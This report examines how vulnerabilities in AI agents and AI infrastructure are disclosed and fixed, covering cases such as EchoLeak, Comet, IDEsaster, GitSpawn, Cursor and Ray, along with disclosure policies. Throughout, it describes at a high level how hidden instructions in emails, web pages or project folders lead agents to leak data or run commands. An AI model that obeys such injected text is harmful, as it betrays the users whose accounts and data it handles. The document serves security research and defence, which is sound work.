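EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a customer's emails and documents. An email could make Copilot reveal private data without the recipient clicking anything. Aim Security, a security company, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Aim published the details on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

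Publication cannot have sped up this fix, although Microsoft may have worked faster because it expected publication. If the fix was complete, attackers could not use the published details against Copilot, though they could try the same idea on other assistants. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders cannot check this, because only Microsoft has the server records and victims would have seen few signs of an attack.

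The repair still took about four months, although customers didn't have to do anything. Even a vendor that hosts its own agent has to work out how to fix the flaw.

Perplexity was much quicker with its first attempt to fix Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. Text on a web page could make the agent act in the user's logged-in accounts. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, a competing browser maker, give the dates in *Agentic Browser Security*. They reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published a description with a working demonstration on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib later added that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, but SQ Magazine reported that Perplexity had confirmed fixing the issue with Brave's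 help.

Both accounts could be true if Perplexity had blocked the attack that Brave demonstrated but not every variation on it. If a fix reduces the chance that a new variation works to 5%, a researcher who tries ten variations still has a 60% chance of seeing all of them fail. A test in which every attack fails is therefore weaker evidence of a fix for prompt injection than for an ordinary flaw, and Brave took a risk by publishing a working demonstration a week after such a test.

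Brave published a second report on Comet on 21 October 2025, 19 days after telling Perplexity that it would, according to PPC Land. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, wrote the same day that it was unclear whether anyone had fixed the flaws it described. Brave was developing its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a competitor's flaws. This doesn't make the reports wrong, and Perplexity acknowledged the first one within two days.

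### A month of daily reports

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published almost daily reports of flaws in AI tools, mostly coding agents. On the project's website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace The Red, 2025), he wrote that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, and that the project also aimed to push unresponsive vendors to act.

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, but 16 of them cover only five products. Rehberger wrote four about the code editor Windsurf and three each about Amp, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. The series therefore provides far fewer than 29 independent examples of how vendors respond.

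Amp's developers fixed the flaws described in all three posts about their product. Cognition, which makes Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's report of 6 April 2025 within days but had not answered questions about a fix more than 120 days later, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. According to Rehberger's slides, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), Anthropic closed his earlier report about an agent that operates a computer because a disclaimer already mentioned the risk. It marked the report "informative", a label for reports that a company does not plan to treat as vulnerabilities.

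In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first fifteen posts and found that vendors had left an alarming number of flaws unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Willison suspected that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. An agent that cannot open web pages or run commands is safer, but customers pay for it to do those things. A publication deadline may not be enough to get a flaw fixed if the only fix is to remove a popular feature. Customers can still use the published information to restrict what the agent may do.

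Publicity doesn't seem to have made Windsurf much more responsive. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, told Windsurf on 1 August that its editor could leak secrets from a user's project, and published on 17 October after 77 days without a reply. Rehberger published the posts about Windsurf during that time. OX Security wrote to Windsurf and Cursor, another code editor, on 12 October about outdated components, and only Cursor had answered by the time OX published. Tenable (2025) exchanged messages with Windsurf in September but had to send two reminders in October before its planned publication date. Windsurf may have been working on fixes without telling anyone, so these records are better evidence of poor communication than of slow patching.

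### The same weakness in many products

The security researcher Ari Marzouk came closest to publishing a prevalence figure for a whole class of agents. Over six months in 2025, Marzouk tested code editors (IDEs) with built-in AI agents and found that hidden instructions could make the agents misuse the editors' ordinary features. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that the findings, which Marzouk called IDEsaster, consisted of more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVEs. Marzouk said that general forms of the attack had worked on every AI editor tested.

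This is a prevalence of 100% among products, not installed copies. The Hacker News named nine affected products. If Marzouk had picked nine products at random from a large market and found all nine vulnerable, the true share of vulnerable products could still plausibly be as low as 72%. But a few products have most of the users, so testing the popular ones is more informative than this calculation suggests.

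If published data show that every editor is vulnerable, an attacker who reads them does not need to find out which one a victim uses. Buyers learn that switching products will not help, so no vendor has much reason to fear losing customers. This result may therefore put less pressure on vendors than one that shows some products to be safe.

Vendors recorded the same weakness differently. One form of data theft received CVEs for Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie but not for GitHub Copilot or Kiro. Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning. Ranking these products by number of CVEs would therefore partly measure how willing each vendor was to have its flaws listed. One Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, had appeared in Rehberger's series four months earlier, so attackers didn't need IDEsaster to learn of it.

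Vendors' responses to a similar report in 2026 are clearer. On 1 September, Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws that could make seven coding agents run commands from a project folder supplied by a stranger. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), developers had fixed the flaws in goose, Codex and Cursor and one of the two in Claude Code, but the other four were still open.

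Hyrax gives different reasons for those delays. Alibaba had accepted the report about Qwen Code but had not finished a fix, so putting more pressure on it might have been unnecessary. The developers of Grok Build had closed an earlier report in July as informative. Private messages had clearly failed with the developers of Hermes Agent, who had not assessed the flaw after six attempts to contact them through five channels.

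Five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated ones that other researchers had already filed, one of them on the same day. That is 63%, compared with the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found for browsers and other software in 2017. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and the two studies counted duplicates differently. Still, a vulnerability that several teams find within months is unlikely to stay secret for long. Security Arsenal knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote about the findings, which suggests that criminals had not yet used them widely.

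When many products share a weakness, publishing it for one product also reveals information about the others. OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day as GitSpawn, and anyone who read them could have looked for the same problem in Grok Build. The security company Sonar had already described the problem in Claude Code in April. The first team to publish therefore partly decides when the information becomes public for every vendor.

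A later release can also undo a fix. In November 2025, Anthropic changed how Claude Code starts up, which fixed one form of the flaw, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour again in a version released on 25 June 2026. Sonar's description of the flaw was already public by then, so attackers could use it again.

paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, points out that the developers of the code editor VS Code had fixed this kind of flaw in 2021. Newer developers repeated the mistake even though there was a public CVE about it. This counts against the hope that publishing flaws will automatically improve later products, though nobody can count the developers who read the old entry and avoided the problem. Even the new report attracted little notice in one place where programmers look for news. A link to it on the discussion site Hacker News, which is separate from the news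 outlet, received three points and one comment.

### Seven months to fix one editor

Opening a stranger's project in Cursor for Windows could run a program hidden inside it. The security company Mindgard reported this on 15 December 2025, according to the timeline in its *Cursor 0day*. A month later, Cursor's head of security replied that an automated invitation to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws, had failed. The programme first closed Mindgard's report as "informative", then reopened it after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard asked for updates several times between February and April but got no answer from Cursor. On 1 June it announced that it would publish, and did so on 14 July, 211 days after the first report.

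According to a customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, press reports quoted the company as saying it had dealt with the flaw on 13 July. If that date is right, the fix came one day before publication, after 168 days of private reports and six weeks of notice. The prospect of publication may well have prompted the fix, but the timing doesn't prove it. Mindgard's post described the flaw as unfixed when the newest version may just have fixed it. The test log was from 30 April, and a new test on the morning of publication might have shown the change.

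Publication let customers protect themselves. Mindgard suggested rules administrators could use to block the hidden program. The forum customer's company stopped using Cursor for a while because its security team could find no official statement that the flaw had been fixed. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* at first described the flaw as outside the scope of its bounty programme, but accepted blame for replying late. In August Cursor added that it had changed the code, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE's publication to 17 July. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reported the fix on 28 July.

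Cursor dealt with other reports much faster than Mindgard's. The company fixed a flaw found by the security firm Novee in February 2026, and Novee waited until 28 April to publish it, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor fixed another flaw in only three days.

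Other companies have fixed flaws or paid for reports without telling customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes a weakness that let text on the code-sharing site GitHub take control of coding agents. Anthropic received the report in October 2025, and Google fixed its product by November. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, dismissed its report in February 2026, then paid a bounty in March. VibeCodeHQ notes that none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Security teams find outdated programs with software that looks up CVEs, so that software could not warn them about this flaw.

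### Ray and Langflow

Attackers have repeatedly used flaws in software that organisations run on their own servers. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Anyone who can reach these machines over a network can run programs on them, unless the owner has restricted access. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the CVE for this became public on 28 November 2023.

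Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), who work for the security company Oligo, report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that attackers were exploiting the missing login by late 2023. That could be before or after the CVE came out, so the CVE may not have started the attacks. By March 2024, when Oligo made the attacks public, intruders had broken into thousands of servers, according to the company, and were using them to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets. Anyscale, which develops Ray, then released a tool to help owners check whether their machines were reachable from outside. The flaw did not affect clusters that Anyscale hosted for customers, because those required a login.

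Of these cases, this one compares hosted and self-run systems most directly, because both ran the same software. Anyscale could protect all its hosted customers itself, while people who ran the software themselves had to read the instructions and set up a firewall.

The number of exposed servers grew anyway. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected machines in March 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the earlier number at a few thousand and found more than 230,000 in November 2025. In one caption they call this a tenfold rise, which would put the earlier number above 20,000. Some of the exposed servers are honeypots, and Ray had become more widely used. The warnings evidently did not stop new users from exposing their servers, but there is no way to know how many more would have done so without them.

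In early November 2025, Oligo found a different group of attackers using the same weakness and reported them to GitLab, which hosted their software. GitLab removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers were using GitHub instead. They lost that storage on 17 November and replaced it the same day. The private report slowed the attackers for a few days, but the servers remained as exposed as before.

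A second Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which had a patch, could let a malicious website run code on a developer's machine. It became public on 26 November 2025, and a demonstration followed the next day, according to ThreatCluster's *CISA Alerts on Critical Ray Project Code Injection Vulnerability* (2026). Attacks were confirmed on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the flaw became public. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The flaw affects Ray versions before 2.52.0, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

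The nine months may overstate how long defenders had. GajShield recounts that Bitsight had seen a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, try to use the flaw, but the attempt apparently contained a mistake that would have made it fail. The first attempt, the first success and the official confirmation can therefore be far apart in time.

CVE-2026-9198, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, let strangers run code on a server without logging in. CISA had added it to the catalogue by 6 August 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). The listing shows that attackers used the flaw but, again, not how soon after publication they began. Attackers tried a new flaw in AI gateways on Zenity's decoys within five days, which suggests that owners of such servers should plan for attacks within days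 rather than months.

### Disputes over what counts as a flaw

In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray's missing login was not a bug, because Ray exists to run whatever code its users send and its instructions tell owners to keep it away from the public internet. The company also feared that a built-in login would give owners a false sense of security, but it promised to add one as an extra layer of protection. By November 2025, Ray had an optional login.

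The disagreement is about whether to judge a product by its intended use or its actual use. Anyscale's argument is reasonable for owners who follow the instructions. But attackers broke into thousands of servers, which showed that many owners had not followed them, and a login switched on by default would have protected some of those owners.

In November 2025, the security company VulnCheck assigned a new CVE to Ray because its login was off by default. The CVE Program's rules favour treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that the entry was withdrawn within a week, on the grounds that it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry. A prevalence study of Ray could report more than 200,000 vulnerable servers or almost none, depending on whose definition it used.

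Cursor similarly argued that customers share responsibility for the projects they open. The argument is less convincing in Cursor's case, because programmers routinely open other people's code and Cursor was able to change the behaviour without taking anything away from users.

A vendor's label for a report is also a poor guide to whether it will fix the flaw. Cursor closed the report described in Mascellino's article as "informative" after fixing the problem in three days, while Grok Build's developers used the same label and left theirs unfixed. Researchers who study vendor responses should therefore retest the software rather than rely on the label.

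### Hosted and self-run products compared

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Who had to act | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft |
| Comet, first report | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025, but incomplete | 20 August 2025 | Perplexity | Not known |
| Comet, second report | Not known | Not known | 21 October 2025 | Perplexity | Not known |
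| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Not known | 6 August 2025 | Cognition | Not known |
| Windsurf (HiddenLayer) | 1 August 2025 | Not known | 17 October 2025 | Windsurf, then users | Not known |
| IDEsaster | Not known | Varied by vendor | December 2025 | Many vendors, then users | Not known |
| Coding agents on GitHub | October 2025 to February 2026 | Google by November 2025, others not known | 2026 | Three vendors, then users | Not known |
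| Cursor (Mindgard) | 15 December 2025 | 13 July 2026, according to Cursor | 14 July 2026 | Cursor, then users | Not known |
| GitSpawn | Varied by vendor | Four of eight by 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Seven vendors, then users | None confirmed at first |
| Ray, missing login | Not known | Optional login by November 2025 | 28 November 2023 | Owners | Late 2023 and 2025 |
| Ray, second flaw | Not known | Version 2.52.0 | 26 November 2025 | Developers, then owners | Confirmed 17 August 2026 |
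| Langflow | Not known | Not known | Not known | Developers, then owners | Confirmed by 6 August 2026 |

Hosted products were not always fixed faster than self-run ones. Microsoft took about four months to release a fix, and Cognition had announced none for Devin after four months. If the vendor of a self-run product writes a patch in three days and users take another 30 days on average to install it, those users are exposed for an average of 33 days. Customers of a hosted agent are exposed for much longer if its vendor takes 120 days to fix it. Hosting helps most when the vendor acts promptly, because customers don't have to install the patch themselves.

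Publishing before a fix is riskier when each owner has to act separately, as with Ray. A report about many vendors reaches users with different options at the same time. When Manifold published, goose users could install a patch, but Hermes Agent users could only change how they worked.

All the confirmed attacks in the table were on Ray and Langflow, which attackers can often reach over the internet without involving a user. To exploit the coding agents, attackers usually have to get a victim to open a particular project or page, which is harder to do on a large scale. Attacks on servers are also easier to detect, since owners notice when someone else's cryptocurrency software is running on their machines. The lack of reported attacks on Comet or Devin may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of detecting them as to a lack of attacks.

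### Cases that stay out of sight

Famous cases are a biased sample because people write about flaws that are dramatic, that affect well-known companies or that a vendor has handled badly. In an invented example, vendors receive reports of 100 flaws and fix 80. Researchers publish all 20 unfixed flaws but only 10 of the fixed ones. Someone who reads all 30 published accounts would conclude that vendors leave two thirds of reported flaws unfixed, when the true share is one fifth.

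Private reports that lead to a fix are particularly easy to miss. CyberScoop reported that Google fixed a flaw in its Gemini coding tool after the security company Aikido reported it privately. This case became public because Aikido wrote about it. Quiet fixes to hosted agents may leave no public record.

Selection distorts the record of attacks in the opposite direction. CISA's catalogue contains only flaws that attackers have used, so the Ray and Langflow cases cannot show how often publication leads to an attack. To measure that, researchers would have to track every flaw published in AI software during a set period, including the many that nobody attacked. Vendors could help by publishing how many reports they received and how long each repair took, including for flaws that the finder never wrote about.

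## Disclosure rules and practices for many small vendors

Existing disclosure rules are better suited to reporting a vulnerability to one company than to thousands of server owners. Most of the published cases involved one researcher and one company with security staff, even if the staff were slow to reply. Someone who finds the same mistake on thousands of MCP servers has to reach thousands of owners, many of whom have never received a vulnerability report.

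### One weakness, several companies

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. One company makes the language model, and another makes the framework, which is ready-made code for turning a model into an agent. A student wrote the MCP server that the agent uses to look up orders. If a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent reveal other customers' addresses, the model maker could train the model to resist such instructions, and the framework's developers could make the agent ask for approval before it sends anything. The student could limit what the server returns, and the shop could restrict what the agent may look up. Each could reasonably think one of the others should fix the problem.

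CERT/CC distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products contain the same flawed component, so one developer writes the fix and the other vendors add it to their products. In a horizontal chain, every vendor has to change its own product. A flaw in a popular software kit for building MCP servers would involve a vertical chain, while GitSpawn was closer to the horizontal case because seven coding agents needed separate repairs. Each extra step between the developer and the system's owner makes a prompt repair less likely. If a fix has to pass through four companies, and each passes it on promptly 80% of the time, about 41% of owners get it promptly.

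Some AI flaws have no obvious vendor. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC describes a warning about programs that sort images or other data into categories. Attackers could fool any such program trained with gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. The people who first described gradient descent had not built the affected products, and CERT/CC could not easily tell which products used it. Prompt injection raises the same difficulty because it affects almost everyone who builds agents.

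A coordinator who tries to organise a joint release will almost certainly either miss a vendor or keep the fastest vendors waiting for the slowest, according to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*. Each additional vendor could also leak the flaw. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five vendors and almost 40% with fifty. CERT/CC therefore suggests shorter embargoes when many vendors are involved. But those vendors may need more time to agree on a fix. Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several makers, stayed under embargo for 216 days.

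### Vendors without a reporting channel

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 (36%) had none. Another 21 offered only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The share without a channel was lowest among companies that make AI models, at 8%, compared with 68% among those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

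These figures probably understate the problem for MCP servers. Piao and colleagues selected companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, so a student who publishes a server in their spare time would not appear. Padilla writes that many MCP packages have a single author and that, in July 2026, there was no standard channel for reporting flaws in them.

A vendor may not respond even when a coordinator is involved. CERT/CC's *CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes* includes a flaw in MS-Agent, an agent framework, that could let attackers run commands on the user's machine. The vendor provided neither a patch nor a statement, so CERT/CC advised users to run the framework only in trusted environments and to limit its permissions. Users who read the note can follow this advice, but CERT/CC cannot make the vendor fix the flaw. CERT/CC also warns that coordinators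 have limited capacity and must choose which cases to accept. It could not handle thousands of individually misconfigured servers this way.

### Project Zero's deadlines

The best-known disclosure deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy* (Google Project Zero, 2019), the team gives a vendor 90 days to release a fix and publishes the details 30 days after the release, so that users have time to install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes at once unless the vendor has promised one by day 104. If the vendor releases the fix during this grace period, the team publishes the details by day 120. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor has seven days, with a possible extension of three.

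Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 84.5% of 1,927 reported flaws within the original 90-day deadline, and 96.9% counting the grace period. Before setting these deadlines, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months or never came. This comparison suggests that deadlines help, but vendors' security teams could also have improved for other reasons.

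A little-known researcher would struggle to match Project Zero's results. PortSwigger reports that Ryan Schoen, a member of the team, cautioned that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports because they trust them and know the team will publish. Mindgard waited 211 days for Cursor, a well-funded company. A volunteer who has abandoned a project will not respond to any deadline. Deadlines also vary between researchers, so vendors cannot assume they have 90 days. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* normally allows 60.

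Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers in the short term. Most of its reports cover one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably find another flaw. But it also says attackers prefer published flaws that take little extra work to exploit, such as mistakes in a product's design. Open MCP servers require no login, so exploiting them takes almost no extra work, and Project Zero's argument is little reassurance about them.

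### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing each vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The team names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and its deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The aim is to shorten the delay between one company's fix and its inclusion in other companies' products. A phone maker that learns of a report about a chip's software can ask the chip's developer about it months before the details come out. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives a mixed view of the practice.

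On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed fix times for 57 reports from 2026. The median was 42 days, and three fixes took more than 90. The developers of FreeType, an open-source program for displaying fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days, while Samsung's mobile division took between 36 and 77 days. Another six reports were past their deadlines without a fix, and five of these concerned Google's own products.

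The page gives less information about the delay that the trial aims to shorten, because the date when the first user's device received protection is unknown for 46 of the 57 fixes. There is also no comparison group of reports that Project Zero kept secret, so the 42 days cannot show whether announcing reports made vendors faster.

Early announcements could help companies whose agents depend on someone else's MCP package, but they are riskier when the project is small. Willis thinks naming a product does not materially help attackers, which is plausible for an operating system with millions of lines of code. But if an announcement names an MCP server with 500 lines, an attacker could ask a language model to check every line that afternoon. A researcher could announce a report about "an MCP database server" without naming it, but then the companies that depend on that server would not know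 to prepare.

### CVEs, GitHub advisories and bounty terms

CVEs help owners only if someone assigns them. The IDEsaster findings showed that some vendors list an AI flaw in the CVE catalogue while others respond to the same weakness with a warning. CERT/CC can assign a CVE itself, which is useful when a vendor does not respond. CPO Magazine reports that the US agencies CISA and NSA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands have published guidance on handling reports and assigning CVEs. The guidance also describes how vendors can use government teams or other intermediaries, which could suit companies too small to run their own programme.

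The private GitHub advisories that Padilla used also let an open-source maintainer work on a fix with the person who reported the flaw and request a CVE. They work only for flaws in code that has a public project page, and maintainers must turn on private reporting before strangers can use it. If a scan finds an open server at an unfamiliar address, the researcher may not know which project it came from or who installed it.

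Companies that accept reports about AI disagree about which problems qualify. Piao and colleagues found ten policies that accepted prompt injection and four that excluded it. Three accepted jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight excluded them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It has a separate programme for reports about abuse of its products, so a valid report may not belong in the main security programme.

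Meta excludes problems that researchers cannot consistently reproduce, a rule that suits ordinary software better than agents. If a prompt injection works 20% of the time, a company that tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time. A researcher can avoid this by reporting how often the attack worked in, say, 200 attempts, and which version of the agent they tested.

Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws of similar severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% promised a response by a certain time, compared with 31% of other policies. These promises matter most to researchers who are planning a publication date, but the policies don't show how often companies keep them.

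A vendor that rejects a report may have the details published sooner. When a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero opens the report to the public and adds its own assessment. This practice encourages vendors to assess reports carefully, but it is riskier for prompt injection, because a vendor may be right that no complete fix exists while its customers still need time to restrict their agents.

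### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively using. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a shared platform. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

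A prevalence study does not trigger these duties, because a flaw can be common without anyone attacking it. Honeypot records could trigger them if they showed attackers using a flaw in a particular vendor's product. The law would then require that vendor to act within a day, far sooner than a 90-day deadline.

The Act applies less to hobbyists than to companies, because it generally does not treat someone who shares free software outside any commercial activity as a manufacturer. Small companies must report, but authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. A business that leaves its own MCP server open is normally a user of the software, so it has no duty to report under the Act. The Act may therefore speed up repairs to commercial agents while changing little for many of the servers in the scans.

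### Shared flaw reports and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a reporting system designed for AI. Researchers would submit reports in a standard format, so that developers could reproduce and sort flaws more easily. AI companies would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The paper's 34 authors included specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy (Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*).

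The case for sharing reports is strongest when attacks work on several products, as many from Gray Swan's competition did. A coordination centre could send such an attack to every affected vendor without publishing it. But a centre holding working attacks on many agents would be a valuable target, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

Volunteers and companies have since built part of this system. FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting platform. *FLARE-AI* (2026) examined 12 existing systems and found that people often did not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely shared what they received. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes an eight-step form that begins with three questions and then shows only the relevant fields. The form produces a report in a standard format that other software can read.

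The person reporting can send the result to AI developers, government agencies or CERT/CC's coordination system, VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that staff then review the report, contact other vendors with the same weakness if necessary, and can assign a CVE. The university does not say how many reports the platform has handled or how many led to repairs, so it is too early to tell whether the platform speeds up repairs. Gold Eagle, a US government initiative announced in July 2026 to coordinate vulnerability reports, reportedly also uses VINCE, according to Aspen Digital. If Gold Eagle brings CERT/CC many more reports, staff capacity could limit how quickly they are handled.

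Legal protection has spread less evenly. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, but in 18% of the others. Since many companies had no policy, these shares imply that roughly one in five of the 264 companies offered a safe harbour. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, points out that broadly worded terms of service can discourage researchers by banning reverse engineering or automated data collection. Bugcrowd would gain business from more disclosure programmes, but its concern has precedent, since companies have threatened researchers and prosecutors have charged some.

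A vendor's safe harbour also covers only what the vendor controls. Even if a framework's developers allow testing, a researcher who wants to test a hospital's agent built with that framework would need permission from the hospital and perhaps from its hosting company. *FLARE-AI* does not solve this problem, because a reporting form cannot change the terms of every company whose systems a scan might reach. This is another reason for scanners to stop once they have confirmed that a server accepts connections without a login.

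### Five practices compared

Researchers can release prevalence data in different ways depending on its level of detail, and they can start some of these practices before others.

| Practice | Who acts | What speeds the fix | What attackers gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish overall figures at once | Standards bodies, hosting companies and buyers | Pressure for safer products | A reason to look for the weakness | Weak |
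| Notify owners privately first | Owners | A message identifying their system | Very little, unless the message leaks | Strong for ordinary websites and servers, untested for AI agents |
| Publish product breakdowns after a deadline | Vendors | Fear of losing customers | A guide to which products to study | Moderate for single flaws, weak for breakdowns |
| Give target lists only to vetted responders | Hosting companies and national response teams | Contact with owners or power to suspend servers | Very little, unless the list leaks | Strong that listing attracts attacks, mixed on repairs |
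| Change defaults | Makers of software kits, registries and hosting platforms | New servers start out safer | Almost nothing | Promising, but without controlled trials |

Evidence on the effects of disclosure is thinnest for overall figures, because no study has measured whether publishing one changed the number of repairs or attacks. Publishing at once still makes sense for a weakness that attackers can easily measure, since delay can leave more systems exposed. Suppose 40 new servers without a login go online each day, and publishing a figure would lead a software kit's maintainers to halve that number. A 90-day delay would then add 1,800 open servers.

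Private notification is the only one of the five practices that researchers have repeatedly tested in randomized trials. Notifying owners raised repair rates by about 2 to 13 percentage points in most of the trials, but owners are hard to find. Contacting the owners of 3,233 open MCP servers would take more than 500 hours at the pace of Stock and colleagues' manual follow-up. Automated emails take far less work but often go unread. CERT/CC's *Contact Management* also advises against copying all recipients into one message, because that would show each owner who else might be affected.

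A publication deadline gives a vendor a reason to act before customers see its name in a table. Evidence from software records and Project Zero supports deadlines for individual flaws, but a breakdown by product may put less pressure on a vendor that can blame its customers' settings. Project Zero's 30 days for installing a fix may also be too short for owners like those in the notification trials, most of whom had done nothing after a month. Researchers could publish the breakdown in two stages, first naming products whose vendors can update every copy, and later those that owners must update one by one.

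A table that lists a product with only three known servers is close to a target list, especially if a search engine can find those servers. Researchers can combine products with few servers into a single row. They should also check whether naming one product reveals a flaw in another, as with Codex and Grok Build.

Izhikevich and colleagues' listed decoys drew extra attacks, which is a good reason to keep target lists private. It is less clear that vetted recipients will use the lists well, since reports sent to national response teams and large hosting companies did poorly in the notification trials. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

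Dividing the list reduces these problems. Eight networks hosted 41% of the MCP services in Censys's count. If each received only its own addresses, a leak from one would expose about 650 services on average. Researchers could first ask each company what it plans to do with its list, and give priority to those that agree to contact customers and report the results.

Changing defaults is especially useful when servers come and go quickly, as exposed copies of Ollama do. By the time an owner reads a warning, the server may be gone and the owner may have started another with the same settings. A software kit that requires a login by default would protect the new server without anyone having to warn the owner. Padilla notes that hosting platforms such as Vercel and Railway give servers public web addresses without requiring a login. These platforms could require a login for new MCP servers and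 let owners turn it off for servers meant to be public, such as weather services.

The evidence for safer defaults comes from individual cases. A required login protected the Ray customers whose systems Anyscale hosted. OpenClaw's new password requirement achieved less because it did not affect older versions and owners could meet it with a one-letter password. Hosting platforms could measure the effect unusually well by requiring a login for a random half of new projects and counting how many in each half were open to anyone a month later.

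### Whether staged disclosure is too slow

Critics of staged disclosure argue that attackers with AI no longer leave vendors enough time for it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the assumptions behind the 90-day deadline no longer hold. One assumption is that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. Some of Manifold's GitSpawn reports were duplicates, which supports Anand's view for flaws in popular coding agents.

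Aspen Digital also considers disclosure over weeks or months too slow. It cites a tracker in which the average time from publication to the first known attack is less than one day. Attacks that began before publication can lower this average, but the figure is still a good reason not to publish exploit details before owners can protect themselves.

Aspen Digital's own figures show why earlier publication may not help. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers after its Mythos Preview model searched more than 1,000 projects. The maintainers had patched only 75, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. Some of the reports were probably recent, so 75 out of 530 is not a final repair rate. But publishing the unpatched flaws would have revealed them to attackers without giving the maintainers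 more time to fix them.

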